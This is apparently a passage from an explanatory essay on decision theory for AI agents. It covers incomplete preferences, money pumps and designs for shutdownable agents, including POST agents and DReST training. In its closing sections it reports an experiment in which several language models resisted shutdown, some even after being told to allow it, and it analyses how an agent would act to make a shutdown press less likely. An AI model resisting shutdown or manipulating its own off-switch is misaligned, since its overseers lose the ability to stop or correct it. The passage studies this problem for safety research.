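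This approach differs from constrained decision processes, in which an agent maximises one expected reward while keeping the expected value of another within a limit. Suppose the assistant has only the slow and fast tools, and must keep the chance of losing the files at or below 5 per cent. Its best policy is to toss a fair coin to choose between them. This gives a 45 per cent chance of a backup today and a 5 per cent chance of losing the files, the most allowed. The coin toss is better than the slow tool, which never finishes today, and the fast tool, which exceeds the limit. This violates independence, under which a mixture of two options can never be better than both. The best policy for a constrained agent can also depend on where it starts.

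An agent with strict priorities violates only the continuity axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and every goal discounted, a single policy that never randomises is best from every starting point. The safety entry in their recursion is not discounted, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. In a task with a fixed number of moves, like the grid, the agent can still find the best policy by working backwards from the last move.

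Shakerinava and colleagues suggest using strict priorities to make an AI system's first goal staying inside a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no outside harm. They acknowledge that goals nobody would ever trade off may be uncommon, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. The rule for finite weights shows why, since a designer who knows all the options can calculate R/δ. The designer cannot calculate it in an unfamiliar environment, and a sandboxed agent has to estimate the chance that each action will let it escape. If the agent compares these estimates exactly, tiny errors will override its ordinary work. If it ignores small differences, the risks it accepts can add up over a long task.

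## Incomplete preferences

Strict priorities still rank every pair of options, but many people have no ranking for some pairs. Dora, a third user of the assistant, keeps the notes for a book on her disk. Like Ann and Ben, she ranks a backup today (A) above a backup tomorrow (B), and both above the loss of the files (C). She would choose the fast tool over the slow one if it succeeded 98 per cent of the time, and the slow tool if the fast one succeeded only 70 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, she doesn't prefer either tool and wouldn't call them equally good, even though she understands the odds and has thought about them.

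### Ties, unknown preferences and gaps

If the two tools were equally good for Dora, any improvement to one would make it better than the other, and she would prefer it. This is true of Ben, who is indifferent when the fast tool succeeds half the time and takes it at 51 per cent. Suppose an engineer raises the fast tool's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.91. If Dora still has no preference, the tools were not equally good for her. A lack of preference that persists after a small improvement to either option is called a preferential gap.

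Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, illustrates this small improvement test with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. The student would still have been undecided if he had learned that he could do slightly more for the war effort.

The test distinguishes gaps from ties but not from ignorance. Dora's utility for B might be exactly 0.93 without her knowing it, and she would then hesitate at both 0.90 and 0.91. She would also hesitate if she couldn't tell the two chances apart. Some philosophers think every apparent gap is ignorance of one's own preference. Wang calls this a minority position and holds that the student's choice would stay hard even if he could foresee exactly what each option would lead to.

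An assistant should treat the two cases differently. If Dora has a definite utility for B and the assistant doesn't know it, the assistant can average over the possible values, as it does with any other unknown. If it considers every value from 0.85 to 0.95 equally likely, the average is 0.90, so it should run a fast tool that succeeds 91 per cent of the time, unless it can easily find out more by asking. If Dora's preferences have a gap, there is no true value to estimate, and further questions about gambles will only show where the gap begins and ends.

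### A set of scales in place of one

Suppose Dora always takes the fast tool when its chance of success is 0.95 or more, always takes the slow tool when that chance is 0.85 or less, and has no preference in between. Every utility for B from 0.85 to 0.95 then agrees with all her preferences. Choosing a single value would add preferences she lacks, so the theory keeps the whole range.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people like Dora. He considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. One of his theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) published a correction under the same title, which restricted it to certain cases. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the general result. If preferences satisfy the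 other axioms in a suitable form, there is a set U of utility functions such that

L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every utility function in U.

A person strictly prefers lottery L to another lottery when L has at least as high an expected utility on every scale in the set and a higher one on at least one. If the scales disagree about which lottery is better, she has no preference between them. The table shows how this applies to Dora.

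| Fast tool's chance of success | Better tool if u(B) = 0.85 | Better tool if u(B) = 0.95 | Dora's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| 0.90 | Fast | Slow | None |
| 0.91 | Fast | Slow | None |
| 0.96 | Fast | Fast | Fast |

The table needs to show only the two ends of the range, because a lottery's expected utility is linear in u(B). If one lottery has the higher expected utility at both ends, it also does everywhere between them.

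Continuity has to take a different form here because the earlier version required a single failure rate at which the person is indifferent between the tools. Dora instead has a range of rates at which she neither prefers one tool nor is indifferent between them. The new version requires that if she considers L at least as good as M at each of a series of probabilities that approach some value, she also does so at that value.

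The proof treats a move from one lottery to another as a list of changes in probability. Replacing the slow tool with a fast tool that succeeds 96 per cent of the time adds 0.96 to the chance of A, takes 1 from the chance of B and adds 0.04 to the chance of C. By independence, only these changes matter, whatever the starting lottery. Dora can shrink an improvement or combine it with another, and the result is still an improvement. If a and b are the changes in the chances of A and B, her improvements are the moves for which

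a + 0.85·b ≥ 0 and a + 0.95·b ≥ 0.

On a graph of a against b, these moves fill a wedge, and each of its two straight edges gives one utility function. With more outcomes the wedge becomes a cone, which may have infinitely many faces. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) uses such cones to extend the theorem to arbitrary sets of outcomes.

Dubra and colleagues also showed that the set of scales is unique in a well-defined sense, although different sets can give the same preferences. For example, the two scales at the ends of Dora's range give the same preferences as the whole range, because adding an average of scales already in the set can't reverse a comparison on which they all agree.

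If the set contains only one scale, this is ordinary expected utility. If it contains every scale that fits the ranking, the only preferences left are those that follow from stochastic dominance. A planner who ranks two tools only when Ann and Ben agree has a set of two scales, Ann's and Ben's. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that the reward functions commonly used to train AI systems assume complete preferences. They suggest utilities that are intervals or lists of numbers instead. Dora's utility for B is such an interval.

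### Choosing across a gap

The set of scales determines which options are better than others. When the scales disagree, the agent still has to choose, so it needs a further rule. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe two in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Under maximality, the agent may choose any option that no other available option beats. Under E-admissibility, it may choose only options that are best on at least one scale in the set.

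With two options the rules almost always agree, but with three they can differ. Suppose the assistant has the slow tool, a fast tool that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and an old tool that gives A with probability 0.44, B with 0.50 and C with 0.06. If u(B) is 0.85, the old tool's expected utility is 0.865, which is higher than the slow tool's. If u(B) is 0.95, its expected utility is 0.915, which is higher than the fast tool's. Neither of the other tools is better than the old tool on every scale, so maximality permits it. But the fast tool is better than the old tool whenever u(B) is below 0.92, and the slow tool is better than the old tool whenever u(B) is above 0.88. The old tool is therefore never the best of the three, so E-admissibility excludes it.

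E-admissibility gives the more sensible answer here. The assistant could toss a coin to choose between the slow and fast tools, which gives A with probability 0.45, B with 0.50 and C with 0.05. Compared with the old tool, the coin toss lowers the probability of losing the files by 0.01 and raises the probability of a backup today by the same amount, so it is better on every scale. If the assistant counts the coin toss as an option, maximality also excludes the old tool.

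E-admissibility can permit different choices under two sets of utility scales that represent the same preferences between lotteries. Suppose the hybrid tool, whose chances of A, B and C are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, replaces the old tool. It is the best of the three if u(B) lies between about 0.889 and 0.909. The rule permits it if the set contains Dora's whole range, but excludes it if the set contains only the two ends. The designer therefore has to decide whether the scales between the ends count.

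When either rule permits several options, the agent can pick one at random or keep what it already has. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a rule of the second kind, which the economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok proposed in 2005. If the slow tool is the default, an assistant that follows this rule will switch to the fast tool only at a success rate of 0.95 or more, as if Dora's utility for B were 0.95. If the fast tool is the default, the assistant will keep it until its success rate falls to 0.85. The choice of default tool therefore determines how cautious the assistant will be.

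The assistant can also ask Dora. She has no ready answer, but Wang argues that people can resolve such choices by deliberating, which lets them form a preference they lacked without learning new facts. On this view, an AI agent that finds a gap can currently only pick arbitrarily, unless its designers let it revise its own objectives. Asking also takes time, and a self-driving car that returned every hard choice to the driver would be useless and probably dangerous.

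### Opaque sweetening

In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare described a case in which someone has a preferential gap between two things and doesn't know which option contains which. In a version with files, Dora has two damaged disks, and the assistant can rescue only one. One disk holds her grandmother's letters and the other holds her own early drawings, and she has a preferential gap between the letters and the drawings. A fair coin flip determined which set of files went on the left disk, and nobody recorded the result. The left disk also holds a $1 voucher. Does she have to prefer the left disk?

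One answer is that she does. Each disk has an even chance of holding the letters or the drawings, and the left disk comes with a voucher either way, so its expected utility is higher on every scale in her set. The philosopher Ralf Bader defended this answer in 2018 by appeal to stochastic dominance.

The other answer is that Dora may choose either disk. If the letters are on the left, she is choosing between the letters plus a dollar voucher and the drawings alone, and the extra dollar doesn't make her prefer one to the other. The same is true if the drawings are on the left. She knows that she would have no preference if she saw what was on the disks, so it's hard to see why she must have one before she looks.

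The two answers differ on whether an option is fully described by its possible results and their chances. Without the voucher, both disks offer the same lottery, so on the first answer they are equally good. Adding the voucher improves the left disk whichever way the coin fell, so the left disk must then be better than the right one. Defenders of the second answer have to deny that the disks were equally good without the voucher. They can say that the two disks are unranked, just as the letters and drawings are, because the disks hold different things however the coin fell.

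The representation theorem assumes the first view, since it applies to preferences between lotteries. An agent that faces many such choices would also do well to follow that view. It would rescue about as many letters and drawings as an agent that ignored the vouchers, and it would collect more vouchers. This argument is weaker for an agent that faces the choice only once.

### Money pumps

The usual argument against incomplete preferences is that they allow a sequence of choices that leaves the agent worse off. Suppose the assistant has the slow tool. It can swap this for a fast tool that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and then swap that for a slow tool that finishes ten minutes later than the original. The delay lowers the slow tool's utility by 0.001 on every scale. This change is too small to give Dora a preference between the fast and slow tools, so her preferences permit both swaps.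 An assistant that makes both ends up with a tool that is worse on every scale than the one it started with.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes pumps that force an agent to lose from pumps that only allow it to. An agent that prefers a slow tool to a fast one, the fast one to a hybrid, and the hybrid to the slow one has to accept each trade for the tool it prefers. An agent with a preferential gap between two tools may accept a trade between them but does not have to. Petersen proves that when the results of trades are certain, no pump can force a loss on an agent, even one that never looks ahead, unless its preferences contain a cycle with at least one strict preference.

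Such an agent might still lose by choosing carelessly. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that it should never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an assistant that gave up the original slow tool for the fast one would keep the fast tool when offered the delayed slow tool. The policy never makes it act against a preference, because it has no preference between the fast tool and the delayed one.

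Remembering past offers doesn't keep the assistant from missing an improvement. Suppose the second swap would instead replace the fast tool with a slow tool that finishes ten minutes sooner than the original. An assistant that refuses the first swap keeps the original and misses the better slow tool. It has to look ahead to avoid this. Thornley suggests the Caprice Rule in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023). The agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something at least as good on every scale and better on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the rest.

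Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, is similar. The agent lists the plans that are acceptable to it now and removes any that another plan on the list would have beaten at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain that it could have foreseen. The proofs cover agents that make a fresh plan at each stage and agents that reason backwards from their own later choices. For an agent that makes fresh plans, the result requires that the probability of a chance event not depend on what the agent intends to do after it. An agent that reasons backwards doesn't need that condition, but without the new rule it compares only the options in front of it at each stage and can end up with a dominated result. A resolute agent avoids this problem by keeping to its first plan.

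### Whether the gaps fill up

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them. They treat such an agent as a committee. Each member has a complete utility scale, and the committee makes a trade only if every member gains. Their example is two people, John and David, choosing a pizza.

| Utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For John | Cheese | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Sausage |
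| For David | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |

John and David choose pizzas as a committee, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so the committee can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. If the two kinds of trade come up equally often, the number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and both gain on average.

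When some trades come up more often than others, the contract can use random numbers to decide when a member gives way. Suppose the committee will have 30 chances to trade mushroom for anchovy and 60 to trade anchovy for pepperoni. If John always gives way on the first trade and David gives way half the time on the second, 30 pizzas move at each step on average. Once the vetoes are gone, the committee ranks all five pizzas and behaves as if it had a single utility scale. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any preferences with a true gap are unstable, because the agent would do better by its own standards if it committed to more complete ones.

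Thornley replies that the argument depends on the veto. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and foresees both trades will already trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, so it would gain nothing from a contract. If it doesn't foresee the second trade, it may miss out on the pepperoni, but it won't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

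Wentworth answers that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered. Thornley responds by treating the first choice as a lottery. Suppose that if the assistant takes the fast tool, it has an even chance of later being offered a swap for the slow tool that finishes ten minutes sooner, which it would accept. If u(B) is 0.85, taking the fast tool is worth 0.8755 and keeping the original slow tool is worth 0.85. If u(B) is 0.95, taking the fast tool is worth 0.9255 and keeping the slow one is worth 0.95. The scales still disagree about which choice is better, so neither is a mistake by the agent's own standards.

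The contract argument has more force when a far-sighted designer, or a training process, sets the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead. Thornley accepts that training might remove gaps in this way, but doubts that it always would. Suppose that half the time an improved slow tool becomes available only to an agent that has taken the fast tool, and half the time an improved fast tool becomes available only to an agent that has kept the slow one. An agent that keeps the slow tool with probability p, and can't foresee these offers, misses an improvement with probability

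0.5·p + 0.5·(1 − p) = 0.5.

No value of p changes this, so fixing the agent's choice in advance doesn't help. If the first case has a probability of 0.6, an agent that always takes the fast tool misses an improvement 40 per cent of the time. A designer who closes the gap in the agent's preferences can't get a lower rate than that, whereas an agent that foresees the offers never has to miss an improvement.

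Another objection is that the Caprice Rule fills gaps in an agent's preferences over time. Once the assistant has given up the slow tool for the fast one, it must refuse every tool that is worse than the slow one, including some it could otherwise have accepted in exchange for the fast one. Thornley concedes this but adds that the agent's preferences would become complete only after it had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

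Petersen's theorems limit this process. They concern an agent that doesn't know all the choices it will face and sometimes discovers that what it took for a final result is another choice. If these surprises offer only options the agent already knew about, they fill no gaps in its preferences. New options can fill some gaps, as when someone unexpectedly offers the delayed slow tool to an assistant that has given up the original.

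Petersen sorts options into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many surprises the agent meets, it remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes, essentially the best in each. Suppose one class contains slow tools that finish a few minutes apart, and another contains fast tools whose chances of success are all close to 90 per cent. The assistant may have to refuse the worse tools in either class, but it will always be free to choose between the best slow tool and the best fast one.

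This guarantee assumes that options can be sorted in this way, but often they can't. Dora prefers both tools to losing her files for certain, so the loss would have to be in the same class as each tool, but the two tools are in different classes. The theorem therefore applies to sets of close rivals, but not to a full set of options that includes some plainly bad ones. It also leaves out chance events, though Petersen suspects they would make little difference.

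Petersen argues that gaps in an agent's preferences don't fill at all when the agent knows every choice that lies ahead. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards either. Once it is walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose the water and might do so next time. Petersen calls the filling of gaps "trammelling", and Wentworth objects that this argument "frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete.

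They largely agree about what the agent will do but disagree about whether its freedom at the start is enough. It probably is for Dora, who has no complaint if the assistant picks either tool and carries on with it. It may not be enough for a designer who needs the agent to stay neutral between two results after it starts acting, as some proposals for agents that accept shutdown require.

### People who have to choose

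The comparisons that developers collect usually leave people no way to answer that they can't compare the two options. Benavoli and colleagues examine what a learner infers when the person has a gap. They assume that she has two utility scales, ν₁ and ν₂, and that when she has to choose, she combines them with weights w and 1 − w. She has no settled value for w, so each choice uses a fresh one, drawn at random around an average t. A strength s determines how closely the draws cluster. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which option x exceeds option y on her two scales. When s is large, she picks x with probability

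P(x ≻ y) ≈ Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ), where τ² = t·(1 − t)/s,

and Φ is the same bell-curve function as in Thurstone's model.

Suppose Dora's two scales set u(B) at 0.85 and 0.95, with t at one half and s at 25, so that τ is 0.1. If the fast tool succeeds 90 per cent of the time, it is ahead by 0.05 on one scale and behind by 0.05 on the other, and she picks it half the time. At 91 per cent she picks it about 84 per cent of the time, and at 92 per cent about 98 per cent of the time. The learner cannot distinguish these choices from those of someone whose utility for B is 0.90 and who makes random errors of judgment, even though Dora made no errors and had no such utility.

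The mistake affects whether an assistant will leave the decision to her. Benavoli and colleagues use a game in which a robot proposes to replace the current option with a new one. It can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either allows the new option or switches the robot off. The robot aims to maximise her utility. If she never makes errors, deferring is at least as good as acting alone, since she will pick whichever option is better for her. If the robot thinks that she sometimes errs and that it knows her utilities exactly, deferring only gives her a chance to pick the worse option.

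Suppose, for example, that Dora's assistant has concluded from her answers that u(B) is exactly 0.90, and it proposes a fast tool that succeeds 91 per cent of the time. Running the tool at once is worth 0.91. Deferring to her is worth 0.84 × 0.91 + 0.16 × 0.90, or about 0.908, because the assistant expects her to choose the option it rates lower 16 per cent of the time. So it runs the tool without asking, even though the slow tool is better on one of her scales.

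A less certain assistant might defer. Suppose it considered 0.86 and 0.94 equally likely values for u(B), and still expected her to pick the better tool 84 per cent of the time. Deferring would then be worth about 0.919, more than the 0.91 from acting at once, because her choice would reflect information the assistant lacks.

Benavoli and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 simulations. In each, a learner received 30 noisy comparisons from a simulated person with a single utility scale. A learner that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities, as a standard neural network does, never deferred. Three learners that tracked their uncertainty deferred in some cases, with small differences between them.

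These results support the case for uncertainty better than they support the title's claim that safety requires incomplete preferences. As the last calculation shows, forcing people to choose between options doesn't by itself stop an assistant from deferring. It does remove the guarantee that deferring is always at least as good, which holds only for a person who appears to make no errors. Benavoli and colleagues show that letting people report that they can't compare two options restores a weaker guarantee. If the person is rational, no other action beats deferring by the assistant's own comparison of the options. This permits deferring but doesn't require it, so the assistant still needs a rule for choosing between options it can't compare.

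### Optimisers that cannot detect a gap

Wang doubts that an extra answer would be enough. Few people can reliably tell a gap from a tie or from uncertainty about what they want, and training large numbers of people to do so is hardly feasible. Wang also argues that the usual designs for agents with several objectives can't recognise a gap, even with good data.

Most of these agents add up their objectives with fixed weights, which gives each option a single score. Any two scores are equal or one is higher, so the agent's preferences are complete even if the person's are not. Other agents use Pareto optimisation, which keeps every option that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another, but this keeps too many options. If the objectives are speed and safety, it keeps both the slow tool and a fast tool that succeeds 96 per cent of the time, though Dora clearly prefers the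 fast one. It also keeps both when the fast tool succeeds half the time, which makes them exactly tied for Ben. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Pareto optimisation keeps both options, because each is better than the other on one objective.

Measuring how undecided an agent is doesn't show whether its preferences are incomplete. An agent that gives two actions equal probability may consider them equally good, lack information about them, or have a gap in its preferences.

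Wang suggests giving the agent several weighted sums with slightly different weights, each representing an acceptable trade-off between the objectives. The agent prefers an option if it scores higher on every sum, is indifferent if the two options score equally on every sum, and reports a hard choice if the sums rank them differently. A small improvement to one option will usually leave the rankings in conflict, as the small improvement test requires. This is the rule of Dubra and colleagues with a finite set of scales, so an agent built from optimisers can detect gaps in preferences after all.

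An engineer who trains five reward models on the same data will get five slightly different sets of weights, because the data don't fully determine them. More data would reduce these differences but would not close the gap in Dora's preferences. For the agent to report that gap rather than its own uncertainty, its scales have to span the trade-offs she considers acceptable, from 0.85 to 0.95 for a backup tomorrow, and she has to supply those limits.

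## Two designs for an agent that accepts shutdown

Researchers have proposed both preferential gaps and strict priorities as solutions to the shutdown problem. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when the people it acts for tell it to, neither prevents nor causes that instruction, and otherwise does its work well. Any one of these requirements is easy to meet alone. For example, a program that does nothing never resists shutdown. Meeting them all is difficult because an agent good enough to be useful usually has a preference about whether it keeps running.

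### Why an agent has a preference about the button

Elliott Thornley, who suggested the Caprice Rule, published theorems about this in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates one of them. An agent has a shutdown button, which it can leave alone or act to make a press less or more likely. Suppose the chance of a press is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, and the agent can change that to 0.1 or 0.9. If the agent expects a utility of 10 with the button unpressed and 4 with it pressed, its expected utility is 7 if it leaves the button alone, 9.4 if it makes a press less likely, and 4.6 if it makes a press more likely. The agent therefore makes a press less likely. If the two utilities were swapped, it would make a press more likely.

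The theorem requires less than full expected utility theory. Its main assumptions are that the agent has transitive preferences, prefers a higher chance of a better result, and predicts its own later choices. The agent must also care about interfering with the button only because of the results.

An agent would leave the button alone if it had no preference between the two results. If its preferences are complete, this requires it to consider the results exactly equally good. Call one possible run of the agent, from start to shutdown, a trajectory, and call the number of time steps before shutdown its length. Suppose an assistant considers copying four folders in one hour exactly as good as copying four in two hours. It will prefer the longer trajectory if a better connection lets it copy a fifth folder in the second hour, and the shorter one if a worse connection limits it to three folders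 in two hours. Exact ties will therefore be rare for an agent whose preferences change with a single folder.

A designer could restore the tie by adding a correction to the utility of shutdown so that it always equals the utility of carrying on. Thornley, Roman and colleagues object in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) that such an agent would act as if shutdown were impossible. It would then have no reason to keep its shutdown controls in working order.

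### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness. A POST ("Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories") agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

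A POST assistant prefers copying five folders in two hours to copying four in two hours. It has no preference between either of these and copying four folders in one hour. Dora's preferential gap closes once the fast tool is reliable enough, but a POST assistant's gap between trajectories of different lengths never closes, even if the assistant would copy a million folders in the longer one.

Agents in the real world can rarely choose exactly how long they will run before shutdown, because almost any action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips, a standard illustration of a badly chosen goal. If the agent allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip in the first time step. If it resists, it makes none in that step but is much more likely to reach a second, where it would make two.

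| Action | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

In this example, an agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent can compare the actions only within each trajectory length, and allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths. Thornley calls an agent neutral if it always allows shutdown in such a choice. More generally, a neutral agent never gives up something it values to shift probability between lengths.

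Gaps in an agent's preferences are not enough to make it neutral. Suppose a set of utility scales represents the agent's preferences, as in Dubra and colleagues' theorem. Each scale counts paperclips and adds a bonus c for a late shutdown. This bonus can be any number, positive or negative, because no number of extra paperclips would make the agent prefer one shutdown time to the other. Allowing shutdown is then worth 1.2 + 0.1c, and resisting is worth 1.8 + 0.9c. Resisting is better when c is above −0.75, and allowing is better when c is below it. Neither action is better on every scale, so the agent has no preference between them and might choose either.

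Thornley therefore adds the condition that an agent with no preference between several results prefers not to spend resources on shifting probability between them. For example, if Dora is content to let a coin decide whether the assistant rescues her letters or her drawings, she should not pay a dollar to bias the coin. Thornley expects capable agents to learn this condition in training, because violating it wastes resources. The condition conflicts with independence, however, as the set of scales shows.

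With this condition, the agent never resists shutdown when allowing it is at least as good at every length and better at one or more. Thornley argues that this covers almost all cases, because resisting uses resources that the agent could have used to pursue its goals. An agent might still block a shutdown control by accident while pursuing its goals, so he recommends having several independent controls.

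Neutrality does not settle some other choices, such as whether an agent should earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 in the next time step. The first option is better if shutdown comes before the next time step, and the second is better if it comes later. Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its expected utilities for each possible length of time before shutdown and ignores how likely each length is. Taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits.

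This rule needs cardinal utilities. The vNM axioms supply a scale within each length. Thornley puts these scales in a common unit using Ramsey's method of comparing 50-50 gambles, where each gamble pairs a result of one length with a result of another. Almost every real choice gives each length some chance, so Neutrality+ ranks nearly all the options that a deployed agent will face, and the gaps in its ranking matter mainly in training.

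A neutral agent behaves like someone who is certain that nothing he does can change when he will die. He would still invest and avoid injury. Thornley defines length by when the shutdown signal arrives, so a robot can also take care not to get hit by a car. If crossing a busy road gives it an even chance of total utility 4 or 0, and waiting gives it 3 for certain, it waits.

### Training an agent to choose lengths at random

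Thornley and his co-authors train agents to satisfy POST with a reward function called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent performs the same task many times in a series, and it earns less for choosing a length that it has already chosen often. If it collects a coin of value c in run i of the series, its reward is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the greatest total coin value the agent could collect at this length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best result at each length worth 1, so a longer run doesn't score higher just because it offers more coins.

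The term (i − 1)/k is how many times each length would have come up if the agent had divided its earlier runs evenly. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has made three short runs and one long one. In the fifth run, the exponent of λ is 3 − 2 = 1 for a short run and 1 − 2 = −1 for a long one. The agent's coins are therefore worth 0.9 times their usual value in a short run and about 1.11 times in a long one.

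The agent can't alternate between lengths, because it can't tell which run it is in or remember the others, so it does best by choosing at random. In a series of two runs, an agent that always chooses the same length and collects all the coins it can earns 1 + 0.949 = 1.949. If it tosses a fair coin to choose each length, it earns 2.001 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of two or more runs, the best policy is to choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible at each.

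They tested the method on simple agents that move around a small grid. In the main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. An agent that ignores the button has time to reach a coin worth 2, and one that presses it can reach a coin worth 3. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten "default" agents whose reward was each coin's plain value. Each agent trained for 131,072 runs, which DReST grouped into series of 64.

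To measure neutrality, they used the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ pₗ·log₂(pₗ),

where pₗ is the probability of length l. With two lengths, this is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

| Average score | Default agents | DReST agents |
|---|---|---|
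| Neutrality | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| Usefulness | 0.936 | 0.900 |

The default agents nearly always pressed the button (a score of 0.199 corresponds to a split of about 97 to 3). The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents.

A designer training an agent for real work may not know m, the best result possible at each length. To see how much this matters, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. A score of 0.5 means choosing one length about 89% of the time and the other about 11%, so the agents still chose both but may have strongly favoured one. A lower λ would preserve neutrality at larger differences in value.

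These agents stored a separate set of action probabilities for each situation, which is impossible for a system that constantly meets new situations. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues have since used deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to train agents that also reached near-optimal usefulness and neutrality in grid worlds.

In each grid of the 2025 experiments, the button added a fixed number of moves, so the agents chose between episodes of known length. The safety argument depends on what an agent does when an action changes only the chance of an early shutdown. Thornley and colleagues leave testing this to future work, along with whether agents built on language models avoid giving anything up to shift probability between results they don't rank.

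### Putting the instruction above the task

Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem leaves out the effect of asking the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep running in general but prefer to shut down once someone has asked it to. The request is also evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will be averse to ignoring it. Thornley replies that this aversion is hard to train reliably.

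Benavoli and colleagues build a preference that depends on the instruction into the agent's utilities. They describe each option by a pair (a, x), where a records whether the agent shuts down or stays on, and x is how it handles its task. They treat shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task, and likewise assume that the value of the task does not depend on shutdown. Under standard conditions, the utility is then a sum,

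u(a, x) = u₁(a) + u₂(x).

No fixed u₁ works. If u₁ is higher for shutting down, the agent will shut down against instructions when the task results are equal. If it is higher for staying on, the agent will stay on when someone tells it to stop. If the two values are equal, the agent's preference depends only on the task, and it again has no preference only when there is an exact tie.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore make u₁ depend on the instruction. The agent gets a bonus G if it obeys the person's instruction, whether to shut down or to stay on, and 0 if it disobeys. This works as long as G is larger than anything the agent could gain on its task by disobeying.

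Suppose G is 10 and each backup the assistant completes is worth 8. Someone tells the assistant to shut down before it has made any. The table compares its options, assuming it could complete every remaining backup if it disobeyed.

| Backups remaining | Utility of disobeying | Utility of obeying | Choice with the bonus | Choice with strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | Obey | Obey |
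| 2 | 16 | 10 | Disobey | Obey |
| 3 | 24 | 10 | Disobey | Obey |

A bonus of 25 would outweigh three backups but not four. Even a single backup can outweigh a finite bonus if the agent is uncertain whether it will shut down. With a bonus of 10, if an action completes the backup but lowers the chance that the agent shuts down as instructed from 1 to 0.9, the agent loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 in expected bonus and gains 8. The bonus would have to exceed 80 to prevent this.

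Benavoli and colleagues use a list of utilities because an infinite bonus for obedience would leave all the obedient options tied, just as an infinite penalty for death left the doctor's three drugs tied. The first entry is 1 if the agent follows the instruction and 0 if it does not, and the second is its utility for the task. Obeying with three backups unfinished gives (1, 0), which ranks above disobeying with (0, 24). When two options both follow the instruction, the agent chooses the one with the higher utility for the task.

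Existing language models do not follow such an order consistently. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time. After an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

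Thorstad considers this weak evidence of a serious danger. Nothing harmful depended on the task, most of the resistance came from one model, and a team at Google DeepMind eliminated it in three models by making the instructions clearer. The experiment is still some evidence that the order of priority has to be explicit. Benavoli and colleagues note that most models in the same experiment resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's messages.

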